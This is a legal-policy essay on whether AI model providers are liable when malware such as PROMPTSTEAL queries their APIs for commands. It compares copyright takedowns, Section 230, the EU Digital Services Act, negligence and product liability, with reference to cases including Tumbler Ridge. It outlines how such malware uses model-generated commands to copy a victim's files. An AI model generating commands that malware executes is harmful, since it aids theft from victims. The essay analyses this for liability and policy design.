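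The law covers only copyright, so a provider cannot use it as a defense against a claim about malware. But legislators could copy its procedure. A researcher would send the provider a key found in malware, the file that contained it and the stored prompt. The provider would disable the key and tell the account's owner, who could object.

A malware law would need a shorter wait, because ten business days is far too long to leave an innocent customer's product without its model. Notices would also have to contain enough evidence for the provider to check, because a dishonest competitor could copy a public key out of the plant-identification app and report it as part of malware. Under the copyright law, anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes is liable for the resulting damage, and a malware law would need a similar rule.

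In *Cox*, the majority treated the section 512 safe harbour as an extra defence, so a company that fails to qualify isn't liable for that reason alone. Justice Sotomayor objected that internet providers now face almost no liability, and so have no reason to follow the safe harbour's procedure. A safe harbour for model providers whose APIs are used by malware would have the same weakness if courts decided that those providers weren't liable in the first place.

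### Europe's hosting exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act contains a similar exemption for any kind of illegal content, including malware. A host is not liable for information that a user provided and asked it to store if it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity. To escape claims for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the material or disable access to it.

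An ordinary request to a model API does not fit this description well. The user provides the prompt, but the model produces the reply. The provider may log both for a month, but mainly for its own purposes rather than because the customer asked it to store them. The act also protects companies that merely transmit users' information without selecting or changing it, which does not describe a model provider either. As with Section 230, SesameOp's stored messages would fit the hosting exemption much better.

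Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, who study technology law in Germany, concluded in 2023 that the EU's Digital Services Act does not cover large generative models by themselves. They proposed applying some of its rules to these models, including those that let the public report illegal content and give priority to reports from expert "trusted flaggers". A provider could argue that its service includes hosting because customers can store conversations and files on it. The EU's highest court does not appear to have decided the question.

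Two other clauses matter for malware. Under the first, a company does not lose the exemption just because it investigates its own service in good faith, though it must act on any malware it finds. The second forbids authorities to impose a general duty to monitor users' information or search for signs of crime. They can still order a company to deal with a particular case, for example by blocking one known prompt.

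Both clauses protect only the intermediary services that the act covers. If model APIs fall outside the act, a country could require a provider to scan every prompt for malware without breaking this ban, though privacy and fundamental-rights law would still apply. The provider also could not rely on the investigation clause, but it would not automatically be liable, because a victim would still need a claim under national law.

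### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The best reasons for protecting hosts from liability apply to model providers too. Both handle far more material than people could review, and nearly all of it is lawful. If a host were liable for every illegal page, it would delete anything doubtful, and a provider in the same position would refuse anything that resembled hacking. Both can also easily remove a user once they know which one.

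However, a model writes the instruction that the malware carries out, whereas a host receives a finished file. This is the strongest reason to expect more of a provider than of a host. Because the model writes each reply, the provider can also check it before sending it, an opportunity that many hosts lack.

Takedown notices also do less against malware like PROMPTSTEAL than against a fraudulent web page. The page keeps harming people until the host removes it, so a notice can protect later visitors. PROMPTSTEAL receives its commands and runs them within seconds, so by the time anyone complains there is nothing online to take down. The provider can still disable the key or block the prompt, but a rule giving it 24 hours to respond to a notice would help only later victims, not the first ministry attacked.

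Anyone can see a public web page and report it, but outsiders can't see requests to an API. A notice system for malware would therefore depend on researchers who capture a sample of it, and would produce far fewer notices than copyright owners send to web hosts. The provider's own monitoring matters more, so the rules for hosts are an awkward fit because they were designed around complaints from others.

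A model provider may be more like a telephone helpline than a web host. Suppose the helpline's staff answer technical questions from strangers, and a burglar calls to ask how to copy files from the computer in front of him. Few people would blame the helpline for answering, but most would if the staff kept helping him after the police had played them a recording of his voice.

### Carelessness

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the provider owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused a loss that the law compensates. General foreseeability is probably the easiest part to prove. Since November 2025, Google has publicly warned about malware that queries models, so no large provider can now call the danger unforeseeable.

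US courts are reluctant to make companies protect strangers from other people's crimes. They usually require a special relationship, such as the one between a hotel and its guests, unless the company's own conduct helped create the danger. In *Bouck*, the judge let a negligence claim continue without a special relationship because Meta had allegedly done more than fail to act. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) lists aiding fraud and unjust enrichment among the other claims that survived at that stage. A victim of PROMPTSTEAL could similarly argue that Hugging Face's service wrote the commands. In a lawsuit over the Florida shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

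Courts have let some negligence claims about chatbots go forward. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that a federal judge allowed most of the claims against Character.AI's maker to proceed. But the boy in that case was the company's user, and most victims of malware have no relationship with the provider.

What counts as reasonable care depends partly on cost. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless for not taking a precaution if its cost (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

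In the earlier invented example, reviewing the 244 keys left after both checks would take about 120 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost about $12,000, or about $85 for each of the 144 malicious keys among them. A provider that skipped this review would look careless if each malicious key caused even $1,000 of harm. Reviewing every key that the first check flagged would cost about $500,000 more and find 36 more malicious keys, at nearly $14,000 each. A court could reasonably excuse a provider for stopping after the smaller review, especially since the larger one would expose thousands of innocent customers' requests to the provider's staff.

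A provider's efforts to prevent harm can also count in its favour. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT made false statements about him. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because the company's extensive work to reduce such errors showed that it had not been negligent. A provider that could document its malware checks might make the same argument.

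The provider might argue that the attackers could have written the commands themselves, as it might in a dispute over the EU AI Act. That defence would be weak in PROMPTSTEAL's case, because the malware could not copy anything without a reply from the model. It would be stronger if the attackers had a second API token ready.

The victim's biggest obstacle may be the type of loss. Pure economic loss is financial harm without injury or property damage, and courts usually don't compensate it in negligence cases between strangers, because one mistake could lead to almost unlimited claims. PROMPTSTEAL copied documents and left the originals in place, so the ministry's main losses would be its secrets and the cost of investigators. This obstacle would disappear if malware shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died. An inflated bill for the owner of a stolen key is also an economic loss,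 and courts would normally let the contract determine who pays it.

OpenAI has recently added a constitutional defence in lawsuits over a different shooting, in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the company's argument that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games. That argument would be weaker for Windows commands that only a program reads than for a chat with a person.

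### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, so a provider can't avoid the rules by keeping the model on its own computers.

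The directive removes the need to prove carelessness but covers only some victims and losses. Only individuals can claim, not ministries or companies. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property they do not use exclusively for work. They can also claim for the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for professional purposes. A family might therefore have a claim if ransomware wiped its photographs, but probably not if PROMPTSTEAL copied them, because copying neither destroys nor corrupts them.

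The family would also have to show that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A court would consider the model's foreseeable uses, including misuse. A model that wrote complete ransomware on request might well be defective, but this would be much harder to show for one that listed the commands for copying a folder, which a model has to do to be useful. The provider might also argue that its model supplied only text, and that the directive does not treat information or mere source code as a product. The family could answer that the product at issue is the model, which lacked safeguards, and not the text it produced. No court has interpreted the new rules on this point.

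Other parts of the directive favour claimants. A manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim when a defect and a criminal's actions together cause the harm. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product is defective once the claimant shows that this is likely. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable.

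The EU has no equivalent law for ministries and businesses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that a careless AI company had caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. These victims still depend on each country's negligence law.

### PROMPTSTEAL before and after the public warning

CERT-UA's investigation became public in July 2025. The last column of the table describes a hypothetical case in which Hugging Face then learned which tokens the malware was using and kept answering its requests. There is no evidence that this happened. The entries for the European rules show what would apply if the ministry were in an EU country.

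| Rule | Before the warning | Afterwards, if it knew the tokens and kept answering |
|---|---|---|
| US criminal law on aiding | No case, since it knew nothing | Possible, but a prosecutor must prove intent |
| US civil law on aiding | Almost certainly no case | Arguable; no court has ruled on generated commands |
| Section 230 | Uncertain, and hardly needed | Still uncertain; knowledge alone would not remove the protection |
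| DMCA section 512 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Digital Services Act exemption | Probably does not cover generated text | Lost even if it applied |
| Negligence | Weak, since the requests looked ordinary | Much stronger on care; economic loss is still an obstacle |
| New Product Liability Directive | Does not apply to a model marketed in 2024, or to a ministry's losses | The same |
| Token owner's contract claim | Weak, since the owner usually bears the charges | Stronger for charges after the warning |

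The public warning would not by itself have given Hugging Face the knowledge in the last column. Actual knowledge in liability law means awareness of a specific unlawful use, here the tokens or the requests themselves, and not just awareness that malware uses the service. A company that read the report without asking for the captured files might avoid a claim for aiding the attackers. In a negligence case, though, a judge would probably ask why it hadn't requested them when doing so would have taken ten minutes.

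The real case would start with an argument about where to hold it, since the victims were Ukrainian and Hugging Face is American. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes a similar dispute. The shooting victims sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, but OpenAI says the cases belong in British Columbia, where the shooting took place and the witnesses and records are.

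### When looking creates liability

If knowing about misuse can make a provider liable, the provider has a reason not to look for it. Online services in the United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel because it moderated its message boards. A competitor that did not moderate had won a similar case four years earlier. Congress passed Section 230 partly so that services could remove harmful posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed.

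The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits raise the same question for AI companies. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in British Columbia killed eight people and then herself. Edelson (2026), a law firm that represents some of the victims, says OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". According to the complaints, a safety team found a credible threat and urged OpenAI's leaders to notify the police, but the leaders only closed the account. OpenAI has admitted the ban, which she evaded by opening a second account. British Columbia has also sued, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

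OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the failure to alert the police. OpenAI says it alerts them when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. If it had never reviewed the account, the families would have a much weaker case, so a cautious lawyer at another provider could advise reviewing less. But the families mainly blame OpenAI for how it allegedly handled its staff's warning, so the lawyer could equally advise acting on such warnings. No court is known to have decided which lesson is right.

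The *Bouck* ruling makes the problem worse. Meta said that software, not a person, had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements. The judge found this defence "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software and so could not claim ignorance. Goldman criticises him for passing too quickly over when a machine can be said to know something. If other courts extended this reasoning to malware, every flag from a classifier might count as knowledge, even though nearly all the first flags in the invented example were wrong.

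*Taamneh* and *Cox* suggest that knowledge alone does not make a general service liable for its users' wrongs. This reduces both the legal risk of searching for misuse and the pressure to act on what the provider finds. Negligence law, however, gives providers a reason to search, because a provider that failed to run cheap, reasonable checks may be liable for misuse those checks would have found. A provider's lawyers could therefore give different advice on whether to search its logs for PROMPTSTEAL's prompt, depending on which kind of lawsuit they feared most.

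One remedy is to extend the EU's investigation clause to model APIs, so that a provider could investigate in good faith without losing any protection it has. A law could also treat a provider as knowing about misuse only after a trained person has confirmed it, so that an automatic flag alone would not count as knowledge. That rule by itself would reward providers for employing too few reviewers, so the law would also need a time limit for reviewing the strongest flags.

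A conditional safe harbour would go further. In 2017, Danielle Citron, a law professor, and Benjamin Wittes, a legal writer, proposed limiting Section 230's protection to services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses. Ohio has similarly given businesses with a recognised cybersecurity programme a defence to some lawsuits over stolen personal data since 2018. The first draft of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given AI developers a defence in some injury cases if an independent body had certified them. These designs reward companies for taking precautions, but a certificate can go out of date quickly, and a company may do only what the certificate requires.

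Other scholars have proposed rules under which ignorance would be no defence. Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner argued in 2006 that internet providers should bear some liability for malicious code that passes through their networks, because the criminals are often out of reach and the providers are well placed to stop the code. Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability, which does not depend on fault, for certain dangers from advanced AI. A provider that had to pay whether or not it knew about an attack would have a strong reason to look for attacks.

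The usual objection to strict liability is that it would make providers refuse too many customers. Assaf Hamdani argued in 2002 that internet companies would exclude legitimate users because the companies receive only a small part of the benefit from what their users do. If a provider earned $20 a month from a freelance security tester and might have to pay millions if the tester turned out to be a criminal, it would probably close the account.

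*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), by Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, discusses AI-generated text that assists crime. It argues against complete immunity and warns courts to consider which technical designs their rulings would encourage. For malware, complete immunity would leave a provider free to keep answering requests from an API key that it knew was being used to rob people, while strict liability would make it wary of every administrator who asked for Windows commands.

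A conditional safe harbour is the best of these options, but it would have to come with a duty. Otherwise, as Justice Sotomayor said of copyright, companies would have little reason to qualify for it. A legislature could make a provider liable for losses it could have prevented after a person confirmed the malware, or after it received a notice with a working key and a captured file. The provider would be protected if it had been running reasonable checks beforehand and disabled the key or blocked the malware's requests within a few hours. The law would also have to specify whether victims could recover economic losses, because without a provision allowing this, the ministry in PROMPTSTEAL's case would still receive nothing.
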